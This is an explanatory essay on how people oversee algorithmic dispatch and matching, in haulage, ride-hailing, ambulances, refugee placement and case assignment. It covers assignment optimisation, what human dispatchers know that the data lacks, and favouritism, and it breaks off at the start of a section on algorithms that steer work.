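# Human Oversight of Dispatch and Matching Algorithms: What a Human Decision-Maker Adds and What It Costs

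## How dispatch decisions are made and where a person can take part

Dispatch means deciding, in real time, which available driver, crew, vehicle or generating unit serves which request. Matching is the related task of pairing members of two groups, such as cases with caseworkers or refugee families with towns, under limits on how many each can take. Algorithms now do much of this work. Some services use full automation, where the algorithm's match takes effect without a person deciding on the individual case. In others, the algorithm is only a recommender. It proposes a match, which a person may accept or override by choosing another.

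There are two main reasons to keep a person involved in dispatch. A dispatcher may know things that are missing from the algorithm's data, such as that a driver is unwell or that a customer's gate is locked until noon. A person may also guard against favouritism, where someone gets better or worse assignments for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the service, such as friendship or bribes. However, human review reduces efficiency, because it takes time and changing one match can make the overall plan worse.

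### The assignment problem

Most dispatch and matching systems solve some version of the assignment problem. The inputs are a cost for every possible pairing and a set of capacity limits. For example, a driver can take one load at a time, and a town can take only so many people a year. The goal is to find the set of pairings with the lowest total cost within those limits.

Let c(i, j) be the cost of giving load j to driver i, and let x(i, j) be 1 if the plan pairs them and 0 otherwise. The algorithm looks for the x's that minimize the sum of c(i, j) × x(i, j), where each driver gets at most one load and each load gets one driver. Some systems instead score how good each pairing is and maximize the total, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.

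Take a haulage firm with two drivers and two loads. The table gives the distance from each driver to each load.

| | Load 1 | Load 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 10 km | 12 km |
| Driver B | 14 km | 30 km |

The obvious method is to assign the nearest pairing first. The shortest distance in the table is 10 km, so driver A gets load 1. Driver B must then take load 2, which is 30 km away, for a total of 40 km. In the only other plan, A takes load 2 (12 km) and B takes load 1 (14 km), for a total of 26 km. Joint optimisation compares whole plans, so it picks the second one and saves 14 km, or 35 per cent.

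The plan sends driver B to load 1 from 14 km away, although driver A is only 10 km away. A dispatcher who checks only this load will suspect a mistake and may well send A instead to save 4 km. But A was the only driver near load 2, which now has to wait for B to come 30 km instead of for A to come 12. The switch saves 4 km on load 1 but adds 18 km on load 2, a net increase of 14 km.

Whether A should take load 1 depends on which other drivers are available. Suppose driver C becomes available, 13 km from load 2 and far from load 1. The best plan is now to send A to load 1 and C to load 2, for a total of 23 km, and leave B idle. Pairing A with load 1 was wrong before C arrived, and it became right without any change to A or load 1.

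The joint plan also gives the customer with load 1 a driver from further away so that the customer with load 2 can have one much sooner. If the firm has promised load 1 a quick pick-up, somebody has to add that promise to the costs, because the total doesn't otherwise include it.

With two drivers and two loads there are two plans to compare. With ten of each there are 3,628,800, and the number soon grows beyond what any computer could list. Systems avoid listing every plan by using shortcuts such as the Hungarian method, also called Kuhn–Munkres, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. The method relies on the fact that every complete plan uses exactly one number from each row of the table and one from each column. Subtracting the same amount from every number in a row or column therefore lowers every plan's total by that amount and doesn't change how the plans rank.

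In the example, subtracting 10 from driver A's row leaves 0 and 2, and subtracting 14 from driver B's row leaves 0 and 16. Both zeros are in the column for load 1, which only one driver can take, so the method next subtracts 2 from the column for load 2, leaving 0 for A and 14 for B. Sending A to load 2 and B to load 1 now uses only zeros. No number in the reduced table is negative, so no plan can have a lower total. The plan's actual distance is the sum of the amounts subtracted, 10 + 14 + 2 = 26 km. On a larger table, the method repeats similar steps until it finds a plan made only of zeros.

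Live systems have the same dependence between pairings. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispatch system at the ride-hailing company DiDi in which each chosen pair rules out every other pair with the same passenger or driver. The paper therefore defines the quality of a dispatch decision over the whole set of pairs rather than pair by pair.

### Requests that have not arrived yet

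The haulage firm knew about both loads at the start. Requests usually arrive over time, and a match that is best now may be a poor one a minute later. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the American ride-hailing company Lyft. A rider requests a car at 6 pm, when driver B is two minutes away and driver A is three. The nearest-driver rule sends B. At 6:01 a second rider requests a car, five minutes from B and ten from A. B is already taken, so A has to go, and the two pick-ups take 12 minutes of driving in total. Sending A to the first rider and B to the second would have taken 8.

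Lyft lets requests collect for a few seconds and then matches the whole batch at once. That batch would still miss a rider who calls a minute later, so Lyft also estimates what a driver can expect to earn in future from each place and time, and uses the estimate when it scores possible matches. Always sending the nearest driver does the most harm when drivers are scarce, because the nearest one is then far away. Long pick-ups take up drivers' time and leave fewer of them free for the next rider.

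Most services nonetheless send the nearest unit. *Real-time Dispatching and Relocation of Emergency Service Engineers* (2019), a study of repair crews, calls this the simplest and most widely used rule in practice. The paper also tests a rule that considers only the engineers who can reach a broken machine in time and sends the one whose absence leaves the rest of the area best covered.

Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026), in *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*, score ambulance dispatch decisions by adding penalties for the response to current calls, for leaving a call in the queue, and for the expected harm to future calls from emptying a station. A planner sets how much weight future calls get relative to current ones. The method may send a more distant ambulance when the nearest one is the last cover for a busy district. In simulations with emergency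 calls from Rio de Janeiro, it had the lowest average total penalty in most set-ups when compared with nine other policies, including always sending the nearest ambulance. It did less well with small fleets, where ambulances often have to cross the city, because the underlying model treats each station as if it worked alone.

### Where the costs come from

Distance or travel time is the easiest factor to measure when comparing matches, and for a haulier it may be nearly enough. Most services also need predictions. A ride-hailing driver can decline an offer, so a good match is of little use if the driver will probably refuse it. In *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026), Lyft values a pair by multiplying its match score by the probability that the driver accepts. Suppose a nearby driver has a score of 8 and accepts half of such offers, while a driver further away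 has a score of 6 and accepts 90% of them. The expected values are 4 and 5.4, so the more distant driver gets the offer.

DiDi predicts more steps than that. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a live dispatcher that estimates, for each possible pair, the chance that the driver accepts, that the driver or the passenger then cancels, and that the trip is completed. A formula combines these probabilities into one weight for each pair, and the Kuhn–Munkres method uses the weights to find the best set of pairs. In industry, people usually write such a formula by hand, according to Liu and colleagues, whose own system learns it from past outcomes.

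The ambulance study shows how much judgement can go into a dispatch formula. Guigues and colleagues multiply the response time by 4 for an urgent call and by 1 for any other. They add a penalty for a poor fit between crew and patient: 6,000 if a basic crew goes to a patient who should preferably have an advanced one, and 1,500 if an advanced crew goes where any crew would do. These penalties are in the same units as response time. For an urgent patient who needs advanced care, the advanced crew scores better unless it would arrive more than 1,500 units later than the basic one (6,000 divided by 4). If the unit is a second, that is 25 minutes. A doctor might set a different limit, and Guigues and colleagues write that the effects of response time and crew skills on patients are not yet well understood for many types of emergency.

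Efficiency means something different in each service. A haulier measures it in kilometres driven, while an ambulance service looks at response time, weighted by urgency, and whether the right crew was sent. A ride-hailing company counts completed trips, waiting times and revenue, and a refugee agency may count how many people find work. Comparing a two per cent loss in one service with a two per cent loss in another therefore requires knowing what each has lost.

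The gains that companies pursue can look small. In a 14-day test in one city, the system of Lyu and colleagues raised the share of completed trips by 0.33 per cent and the value of rides by 0.47 per cent. Such differences add up on a large platform. Azagirre and colleagues estimated that Lyft's new matching method brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. If habitual overrides reduced revenue by the same fraction of a per cent, the loss would be just as large, and no dispatcher would notice it in individual cases.

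### The roles a person can hold

A person can enter this process at several points. The roles below differ most clearly in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unaided | Picks the match from their own information | There is no match |
| Choosing with a recommendation | Picks the match with the algorithm's proposal in view | There is no match |
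| Approving | Confirms or refuses a match that the system has prepared | The match waits |
| Vetoing | May stop or change a match within a set time | The match takes effect |
| Handling exceptions | Decides only the cases that the system passes on | Routine matches take effect and the exceptions wait |
| Setting the rules | Fixes costs, limits and filters in advance, and revises them | Every match takes effect |
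| None | Takes no part | Every match takes effect |

For a long time, placement officers in the United States decided where to resettle refugees without help from an algorithm. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (2019) describes how these officers consider a family's nationality, structure and medical needs, and ask local offices whether they can take the case.

On many screens, choosing with the help of a recommendation looks the same as approving an action, but the two differ in who starts the action. Guidelines for automated ships, reprinted in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), treat them as separate levels. At one level, the system suggests an action, and the human decides and acts. At the next, the system starts the action, and the human must confirm it.

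The break between approving and vetoing is sharper. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a person who approves to a gate, which lets nothing through until somebody opens it, and a person who can veto to a switch, which stops a running process only when somebody throws it. They point out that a well-known scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, treats the move from approval at level 5 to a timed veto at level 6 as one more small step. But when the dispatcher is at lunch, loads that need approval wait, while loads subject only to a veto leave.

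Common terms do not mark this distinction consistently. In the ship guidelines just mentioned, "delegated" control means that a human must confirm each decision. In a British code of practice that the National Academies also reprint, it means that the vessel acts unless the operator objects in time. The meaning of "human in the loop" also varies. It usually covers any arrangement in which a person must approve a decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. Baum and Laux reserve the term for people whose contribution is necessary, and describe those who can only make corrections as "on the loop".

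Handling exceptions requires a deferral rule for which cases the algorithm decides and which it passes to a person. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that dividing the cases is part of automation itself, and that an organisation need not choose between automating everything and automating nothing.

Setting the rules is the least visible role, but it affects the most cases. Someone at DiDi decides how far away a driver can be before the pair is excluded from matching, and someone at Lyft decides what the weights should reward. Azagirre and colleagues report that most improvements to Lyft's matching over the years came from carefully choosing weights and filters. Their newer system adjusts the weights automatically as results come in, so people instead choose which results should count.

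### Deciding cases and supervising the system

A person who chooses, or approves, decides each case. A supervisor watches over a process that runs without them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines human oversight in the second way, as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. (Whether a given arrangement is enough for the law is a separate matter.)

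Baum and Laux classify supervision by when it happens. A controller who watches a live map and pulls a driver off a job supervises in real time. A manager who reviews last week's assignments and then changes a weight supervises after the fact. Someone who forbids any match that would keep a driver on the road for more than ten hours supervises in advance, and revisits the limit when the results come in. Only the controller can change a particular match. The manager's review comes too late to help a driver who had a bad assignment, but it may spare others the same.

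One person may do several of these things in a single shift. A freight dispatcher might approve every hazardous load, keep a veto over the rest, and set the maximum distance each Monday. The level of automation also depends on which decision is being considered. When DiDi's software offers a trip to a driver, the offer is fully automated because nobody at the company approves it, but the trip goes ahead only if the driver accepts. Drivers make that choice in their own interest. They cannot see the other possible matches, and nobody has asked them to protect the other passengers.

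Baum and Laux also distinguish between people who could have reached the same judgement without the machine and people who see the case only through what the machine shows them. A dispatcher who rings the driver is in the first group. A dispatcher who has only a ranked list on a screen is closer to the second, and is a weaker check on the list even with full power to refuse it.

### How tempo limits the choice of role

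Lyu and colleagues describe a dispatch system that runs in fixed two-second cycles. In each cycle, it lists the possible pairs, predicts the outcomes, computes the weights and solves a new assignment problem, all within about 200 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person even to read the list.

Workload and deadlines both limit human review of dispatch decisions. If r cases arrive each second and a person needs s seconds for each, the service needs r × s people at work at any moment. One small city in DiDi's system produced 44.3 million dispatching records in 38 days, or between 13 and 14 a second. At ten seconds each, checking them all would occupy about 135 people around the clock. Perhaps only some of those records are final matches, and a rich company could hire enough people to check those. Hiring does not help with the deadline, however. If a dispatcher thinks about one pairing for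 30 seconds, 15 matching cycles pass. Either the driver and the passenger wait through all 15, or the software matches them with somebody else.

Lyu and colleagues faced the same deadline when they wanted a large language model to write profiles of drivers and passengers that would improve the predictions. The model was far too slow for the live cycle, so it runs beforehand and the dispatch system looks up the stored result, which adds less than a hundredth of a millisecond per pair. People can apply their judgement to a two-second system in much the same way, by writing rules in advance. Baum and Laux give the parallel example of a self-driving car braking in an emergency, where nobody can step in during the braking but a person can adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes. Supervisors of a ride-hailing system can also review it later, or take over the few cases that can wait, such as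 complaints.

Ambulance dispatch leaves more room for a person to intervene. Guigues and colleagues count a dispatch as immediate if it happens within a minute or two of the call. Part of that time goes to scripted questions that sort the emergency into one of 30 to 40 types of complaint. Their program chooses an ambulance in a few thousandths of a second because it does the heavy computing in advance, so a dispatcher has time to look at the recommendation and refuse it. However, almost all of the delay from this review comes from the dispatcher, and delay is especially harmful in a cardiac arrest.

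Refugee placement is one of the slower kinds of matching. American agencies place families in weekly batches, usually months before they arrive, according to *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), which presents placement software that staff can override. An officer can spend days on a difficult case and call three towns about it. Such an agency can give a person any role in the table, including those a ride-hailing company has to rule out.

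Organisations can partly choose how quickly they make these decisions, however. Other countries with a similar process place each refugee family immediately, either on processing or on arrival, according to *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020). Ambulance services, by contrast, may hold minor calls in a queue while few crews are free. Where waiting does little harm, an organisation can delay a decision long enough for a person to make it.

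## What the dispatcher knows that the model does not

Holding a match for a person to review makes sense only if that person is likely to improve it. The usual reason to expect an improvement is that the person has private information, meaning facts relevant to the match that are missing from the algorithm's data.

The argument for keeping a person on these grounds has four premises:

- The person has private information.
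- The information changes which match is best.
- The person acts on it more often than on mistaken hunches.
- Nobody can cheaply put the information into the algorithm's data.

The argument depends on all four premises. Dispatchers whose knowledge never changes a match add only delay. If a clerk could type the same knowledge into a form, the firm needs the form more than it needs a dispatcher to review every match. The premise about hunches concerns people's judgement rather than the information, and a dispatcher can meet the other three and still fail that one.

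### When a private fact changes the best match

In the haulage example, the best plan sent driver A to load 2 and driver B to load 1, for a total of 26 km against 40 km for the alternative. Suppose the dispatcher knows that B is 10 km further from both loads than the screen shows. Both totals rise by 10 km, so the recommended plan is still 14 km shorter and the dispatcher's knowledge doesn't change the match.

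A fact about one pairing can change which plan is best. If a closed bridge adds 20 km to B's trip to load 1 and nothing to the other trips, the recommended plan totals 46 km, and the alternative is better at 40 km. If the detour is only 10 km, the recommended plan totals 36 km and remains the best. A fact therefore changes the best plan only if it affects some of a driver's possible trips more than others, and the difference exceeds the margin between the recommended plan and the best plan that avoids the affected pairing.

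When there are more drivers than loads, a single fact about one driver can change the recommendation, because the plan can leave that driver idle. An ambulance with a flat tyre is a simple example. But when every driver has to work, much of what a good dispatcher knows about individual drivers doesn't change the recommendation.

### What dispatchers know

*Implementing real-time optimization models* (Powell, Marar and colleagues, 2002) describes what went wrong when a real-time model for assigning drivers to loads went into use in truckload haulage, in which a truck carries a full load for a single customer. The biggest obstacle was that the model lacked information. Powell and colleagues wrote that computers are very good at processing large quantities of data, while people are very good at challenging what is in the computer and adding "head knowledge" to it.

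Powell and colleagues also compared the model's recommendations with actual decisions over six months of transactions, the first such comparison they had seen. Although the model was in regular use, they concluded that the gains would have been significantly larger if dispatchers had used it more.

Both findings can be true if dispatchers had good reasons for some refusals and poor reasons for others, but it is hard to tell from records how many there were of each. To evaluate a refusal, somebody has to estimate how the refused match would have turned out. If the estimate uses the model's own figures, a dispatcher who avoided a locked gate will appear to have wasted 15 km, because neither the recommendation nor the estimate accounts for the gate.

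Tom McLeod, who founded a trucking-software company, also sees incomplete data as the main obstacle to fully automated dispatch, according to *Virtual Dispatcher May Be Virtually Ready*, an undated Transport Topics article. The article adds that the problem affects people as much as machines.

A study in Wales describes head knowledge in more detail. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed the two-person desk that sends out the country's critical care teams, which travel by helicopter or car and can give patients at the roadside treatment that normally requires a hospital. The control centre receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. The ordinary ambulance service deals with all of them, and the desk also sends a team to about 15. One of the two staff is a clinician who also works shifts in the field, and the other is an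 experienced allocator. A researcher spent more than 50 hours getting to know their work and recorded 22 hours of it in detail over five shifts.

The staff first choose which calls to open from a list that gives each call one line. They then read the fuller records of those calls and choose which to investigate, by listening in or contacting somebody at the scene. Finally, they decide whether to send a team. Fewer than 2 per cent of calls get the closest attention.

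Much of the information staff use in the final decision is not in any database. They remember which teams are out and when each is likely to be free. They know the actual skills and equipment of the ambulance crews near a patient, which often differ from the official record. At the start of the shift, they find out which hospitals are short of capacity and which team has an equipment problem, and they keep this in their heads or on paper because it can change within the hour. The two staff members updated each other on the general situation about every four minutes, usually without being asked.

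Staff get some of the information only by asking for it. A clinician who hears a baby crying during a call about a choking child next asks whether that baby is the patient. After a road accident, staff may ask how far away the cyclist landed or whether the van has a dent.

Many of these facts are about a particular pairing of team and patient, so they can change the best match. If the ambulance crew already with a patient can do most of what that patient needs, a critical care team is less useful there but just as useful everywhere else.

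Wilson and colleagues do not measure how often such knowledge led to a better dispatch, which would be difficult to do from the service's records. If a patient dies before the team can begin treatment, the record looks the same as one for a needless trip. It is also hard to identify patients who needed a team and never got one. Three of the five authors work for the service, so they know the job well but have a stake in the findings.

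The staff also miss things. At busy times the list can hold 250 calls, but a screen shows fewer than 50. When both staff members are busy with teams in the field, nobody looks at the list for anywhere from a few minutes to more than half an hour. Although a program lacks some facts the staff know, it could read every line as it arrives.

Delivery couriers should also have plenty of private information, because they work in the same areas day after day. In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) examined six months of parcel deliveries in Shanghai. They modelled travel speeds from past trips and computed the fastest order for the remaining stops each time a courier chose where to go next. Couriers went to the computed next stop in 47 per cent of about 354,000 choices. The share was 65 per cent with two parcels left, when choosing at random would give 50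 per cent, and fell below 30 per cent with 14 or more.

The couriers strongly preferred nearby stops. Between two equally distant stops, they were more likely to choose the one that came next on the computed route, but they were no longer more likely to do so once that stop was about 37 per cent further away in both distance and time. Distance influenced them more than travel time did, especially in the evening rush hour and when many parcels remained. Their routes had a predicted travel time 54 per cent longer than the computed route's at the median, and 91 per cent longer on average.

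The couriers' routes took longer than the speed model predicted, by 51 per cent at the median and 98 per cent on average. If the couriers knew about quicker roads, their routes should have taken less time than predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that couriers probably have no better information about traffic than the algorithm uses.

Part of that gap may arise because they predicted times by dividing distance by predicted speed. Suppose a courier covers a 4 km leg at 2 km/h on half of all days and at 6 km/h on the other half. (The speeds are low because they include the time spent handing over the parcel.) The average speed is 4 km/h, which gives a predicted time of an hour. But the leg takes two hours on the slow days and 40 minutes on the fast ones, an average of 80 minutes. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of average speed would therefore make this courier look slow.

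The comparison also leaves out most of what a courier might know besides traffic. Couriers may avoid a street with a school in the morning, or visit an office when someone is there to sign, and the computed route accounts for neither. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also do not know what the couriers' own navigation tools recommended, so the 47 per cent is not a compliance rate. Still, more experienced couriers followed the computed route about as often as newer ones did. If local knowledge explained most of the departures, the pattern would probably change as couriers learned their area.

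### What happened when managers stopped assigning cases

To find out whether private information improves matches, researchers need to compare outcomes, preferably after randomly assigning who does the matching. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report such an experiment at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts handle cases against firms suspected of breaking environmental rules. A case expires if the agency does not decide it within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges, or twelve months with the one extension allowed. Team leaders had always chosen which analyst got which case. In 2023, facing a large backlog, the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts and developed an algorithm to assign the work.

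The algorithm drew up a list of cases for every analyst. A random draw within each of eight economic sectors then decided which analysts would keep their lists. The agency erased the other lists, and managers assigned those cases as they saw fit. The final sample had 56 analysts with 833 cases in the algorithm's group and 39 analysts with 572 cases in the managers' group. The two groups had similar shares of complex and urgent cases, so they differed mainly in which analyst got which case.

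Before the experiment, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the algorithm would increase the share of cases finished on time. By the end of 2023, however, analysts in the managers' group had finished 44.1 per cent of their cases, compared with 37.8 per cent in the algorithm's group. After adjusting for differences in cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimated that the algorithm lowered the rate by 5 percentage points. Their text compares this with a rate of about 40 per cent under managers, but their tables show that 40.4 per cent is the rate for both groups together. Relative to the managers' 44.1 per cent, the 5-point drop is a loss of about one timely case in nine.

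The statistical evidence for this loss is fairly weak. The estimate has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the data are roughly compatible with a loss of 10 points and with no loss. The estimate is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. Without the adjustments for cases and analysts, it is 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is not significant at either level. When the researchers reshuffled the analysts between the two groups 1,000 times on a computer, about 7 per cent of the reshuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

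Nine of the original 104 lists dropped out before the work began, seven of them in the managers' group. The remaining groups were similar in age, education and experience at the agency, but may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

Speed did not seem to reduce quality, since fines, appeals and the results of appeals were similar in both groups. But these outcomes exist only for cases that got far enough to have them, so we can learn little from them about the cases that the algorithm's group left unfinished.

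Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, meaning those with more than about five years of relevant legal work. In the managers' group, a case on an experienced analyst's list was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a case on a less experienced analyst's list. In the algorithm's group, the difference was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The loss in timely completion was also concentrated in complex cases, at about 9.5 points, compared with less than 1 point for simple ones. In a similar test in the paper's appendix, the difference between complex and simple cases is smaller and not statistically significant.

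Giving complex cases to experienced analysts increases output only if experience matters more for complex cases than for simple ones. Suppose an experienced analyst finishes 60 per cent of simple cases and 50 per cent of complex ones, while a new analyst finishes 50 and 40 per cent. If there are equally many of both kinds and each analyst takes one kind, the pair will finish half the cases whichever way the manager divides them. If the new analyst instead finishes only 20 per cent of complex cases, the pair will still finish 50 per cent overall when the experienced analyst takes the complex ones, but only 40 per cent when the new analyst does. Ferreira and Cermeño León do not test directly whether experienced analysts had this extra advantage in complex cases, so their explanation of the loss is plausible but not established.

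They also tested whether sharing the work out more evenly had helped. An analyst who gets an unfairly long list may lose motivation, and the algorithm was meant to prevent this. If evening out the work had helped, the algorithm should have done relatively better in teams where the distribution was most uneven. Its effect did not detectably vary with any of the three measures of unevenness they tried. Teams with an above-average spread of workloads had an on-time completion rate 17 points higher, but teams were not randomly assigned to managers who distributed work unevenly, so the spread may not be the cause.

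It is less clear that managers did better because of private information. The algorithm shuffled the cases at random within each sector and level of urgency, divided them evenly among the analysts, and scheduled the cases each analyst had time for. It repeated this 100 times with different shuffles, and the agency used the schedule with the most cases due to finish by the end of the year. The algorithm never compared how well two analysts would handle the same case, which solving an assignment problem would require. It also did not use the analysts' experience, which the agency had on file.

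The only thing managers visibly did better, therefore, was take account of analysts' experience, which was in the personnel records. Ferreira and Cermeño León suggest that managers also knew who wrote well and who was reliable under time pressure. That may be true, but the data cannot separate the effect of such knowledge from the effect of recorded experience. More than 60 per cent of the analysts had joined the agency that year, so managers had had little time to get to know them. An algorithm that took experience into account might have closed some or all of the gap.

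The experiment may also overstate how well managers normally perform. They assigned only their own group, instead of every analyst in the unit, so they could give each decision more attention than usual. No group had the algorithm propose a list that a manager could change. The experiment compares full automation with unaided choice, so it doesn't show how well the two would have performed together.

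A second experiment on the same cases tested a milder kind of automation. For randomly chosen cases, the analyst's list showed dates by which the algorithm suggested finishing each stage. Showing the dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, again significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among cases assigned by managers, those with dates were 5.3 points more likely to be finished on time than those without. Among cases assigned by the algorithm, the difference was only 0.5 points.

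Ferreira and Cermeño León interpret this as a sign that automation works best when it supports managers' discretion. But the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. Some of the gain may also have come from analysts shifting effort from undated cases to dated ones. In the managers' group, analysts with a larger share of dated cases finished more of their work overall, which counts against that explanation. However, managers had chosen who got the dated cases and may have given more of them to faster workers.

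### What can be put into the data

The knowledge in these studies falls into three groups, which differ in how hard it would be to give them to an algorithm.

| Kind of knowledge | Examples | What the algorithm would need |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that somebody could record | An analyst's experience, a gate's opening hours, a driver's promised day at home | A field in the database and a cost or limit that uses it |
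| Facts that change too fast | When a team will be free, today's hospital capacity, faulty equipment | Live data, or constant entries by busy staff |
| Skilled judgement | What a noise on the line means, which question to ask after a crash | Many examples of good decisions, and a way to ask questions |

Firms already put many recordable facts into their dispatch formulas. Powell (2020), in *Sequential Decision Analytics for the Truckload Industry*, explains how to do it in a paper for a company that sells dispatch software. The method starts with the ordinary cost of a pairing and adds a term for each further consideration:

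adjusted cost(i, j) = c(i, j) + θ₁ × φ₁(i, j) + θ₂ × φ₂(i, j) + …

Each φ measures some feature of giving load j to driver i, and each θ sets how much that feature counts. For example, φ₁ could be how many days late the load would make the driver for a promised weekend at home. If the firm sets θ₁ at 100 km per day, the algorithm adds a 200 km penalty to a load that brings the driver home two days late. It then considers the promise in every plan it compares, while a dispatcher may remember it only after making the rest of the plan. Powell's other examples include late pick-ups, drivers' revenue targets and the use of two-driver teams on long trips.

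Adding such terms can take a lot of work. Powell says that choosing the features and setting their weights takes "considerable experience" of both real data and real operations, and a lot of guesswork unless the firm has a good simulator. The American haulier Schneider National wanted a simulation of its fleet that performed as well as its experienced dispatchers. Simão, George and colleagues had to represent more than 6,000 drivers and their loads in great detail to build it, as they describe in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Captures Fleet Operations for Schneider National*.

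Companies can also infer missing facts from what people do. If no driver ever goes straight from one stop to another, there may be a reason, even if nobody has written it down. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul report that the delivery company DHL uses such patterns to identify which moves between stops are feasible. Marar and Powell (2009), in *Capturing incomplete information in resource allocation problems through numerical patterns*, developed a related method and applied it to data from a large freight railway. But an algorithm that learns from people may copy their bad habits along with their knowledge. One that learned from the couriers in Shanghai might learn which streets to avoid, but also to go to the nearest stop too often.

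Recording fast-changing facts is a different problem, because somebody has to keep entering them. Wilson and colleagues write that this would be prohibitively burdensome at the Welsh desk and would take attention away from clinical decisions. They counted about ten updates an hour between the two staff on the general situation. If each update took 20 seconds to type, this would use about three and a half minutes an hour between them, which does not sound prohibitive. But the staff gave 22 updates in one busy hour, and busy hours are when they have the least time to type. The count also leaves out whatever they learned from crews and hospitals and did not repeat to each other.

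Automatic data feeds would avoid the typing, but Wilson and colleagues found that supplying them for the final decision to send a team would require the service to connect many separate systems and create new ones. A vehicle's position data would not show that the crew expects to be with a patient for another 20 minutes.

Judgement is harder still to transfer, partly because people often cannot explain how they decide. The Welsh staff wanted an algorithm's help only with the first step, choosing which calls to open, and the project settled on a simple score next to each call on the list. The staff did not believe that a program could question a caller in real time or explain itself as briefly as a colleague can. The project did not test a program at the later steps, so these remain expectations.

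A lack of examples would limit even a very capable program. About 15 of 2,000 calls a day lead to a dispatch, and there is no reliable record of which other patients would have benefited from one, so the outcomes do not show clearly which decisions were right. Wilson and colleagues regard the staff's expertise as the best available source of training data. A program trained on it could become as good as the staff, but nobody could easily check whether either was making the best decisions.

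A common objection to the argument from private information is that better data will eventually make the person unnecessary. This is often right for facts that somebody could record. The Peruvian agency did not need a manager to tell it which analysts were experienced. If a dispatcher overrides the same match every week because the same gate is locked, the firm should put the gate's opening hours into the system.

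Some kinds of fact come up too rarely to be worth adding to a firm's system. Suppose adding a field costs £500 and each use saves £20, so the field pays for itself after 25 uses. A water main may burst outside a customer's yard only once, so no firm would add a field for it. But if a thousand different one-off problems come up in a year, a dispatcher who saves £20 on each saves the firm £20,000.

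Software that can read ordinary text reduces this limit. A dispatcher could type "yard flooded until Thursday" even if the system has no field for floods, and a language model could turn the note into a restriction on the match. But someone still has to find out about the flood and think to report it.

A person who supplies such facts need not also choose the match. When the haulage firm has its third driver, C, the algorithm recommends sending A to load 1 and C to load 2, for a total of 23 km. Suppose the dispatcher knows that A's truck is too long for the yard at load 1. If the dispatcher simply replaces A with B, the total is 14 + 13 = 27 km. If the dispatcher enters the restriction and reruns the algorithm, it sends B to load 1 and A to load 2, for a total of 26 km. The saving is only 1 km here, but a large fleet has more possible rearrangements than a dispatcher could check.

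Private information is therefore a better reason to let people correct the data than to let them choose the match. The case for also letting them choose is strongest when their knowledge is hard to express as a fact or would take too long to enter. For example, a clinician in Wales who thinks a call sounds worse than its description may not be able to explain why in time for an algorithm to use the explanation.

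## Whether a human dispatcher reduces favouritism or adds it

A dispatcher who can override a match because a call sounds serious can also override it to help a friend, and other people often cannot tell which reason the dispatcher had. Yet protection against favouritism is the other main argument for keeping a human dispatcher.

### What counts as favouritism

An assignment is favouritism only if the reason for it is unrelated to the purpose of the service. Unequal assignments alone do not prove favouritism, because they can have other causes.

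A company may deliberately build a preference into its algorithm. For example, a ride-hailing company that is short of drivers late at night may give priority to people who work then. This preference has an operational reason, so it is not favouritism, though drivers may still think it unfair. But a preference built into software can still be favouritism, as when the owner of a haulage firm sets a weight that sends the best loads to a nephew.

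Inequality can also arise without anyone intending it. If every truck with spare food goes to the food bank nearest its route, a food bank beside a motorway will get more food than one in the hills.

An exception to the usual rule is justified if the service accepts the same reason from anyone. Taxi drivers at New York's Kennedy Airport wait in a holding lot, typically for two to three hours, and leave in the order they arrived. A driver who gets a fare to a nearby place such as Brooklyn gets a "shorty" ticket to skip the lot next time, according to QNS's *DA* (2014), a local news report. Dispatchers may not sell these tickets, and one who does is showing favouritism, even though the ticket looks the same as any other.

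A harder case is a haulage dispatcher who gives the short run to a driver whose child is ill. The illness has nothing to do with the load, so if the firm's only purpose is to move loads cheaply, the dispatcher has favoured one driver over another. But a haulier also has to keep its drivers, and Powell's truckload formula already includes a penalty for getting a driver home late. If looking after drivers is part of the firm's purpose, the short run can be a justified exception.

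A dispatcher could use that reasoning to justify almost any kindness, since most kindnesses help keep a driver. The dispatcher also has to be willing to do the same for every driver in that position, including those they dislike.

A single decision cannot show whether a dispatcher favours friends. Suppose that over a year a dispatcher gets ten requests for a short run from friends and ten from other drivers, all for equally good reasons. The dispatcher grants nine of the friends' requests and three of the others'. Each of the 12 overrides has a legitimate reason, but the dispatcher has still favoured friends. Someone reading a log of overrides could not detect this unless the log also included the eight refusals.

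### Can a person correct an algorithm that steers work?

People who argue that a human dispatcher reduces favouritism claim that algorithms steer good work towards some workers. They also assume that a dispatcher can see this happening and will correct it.

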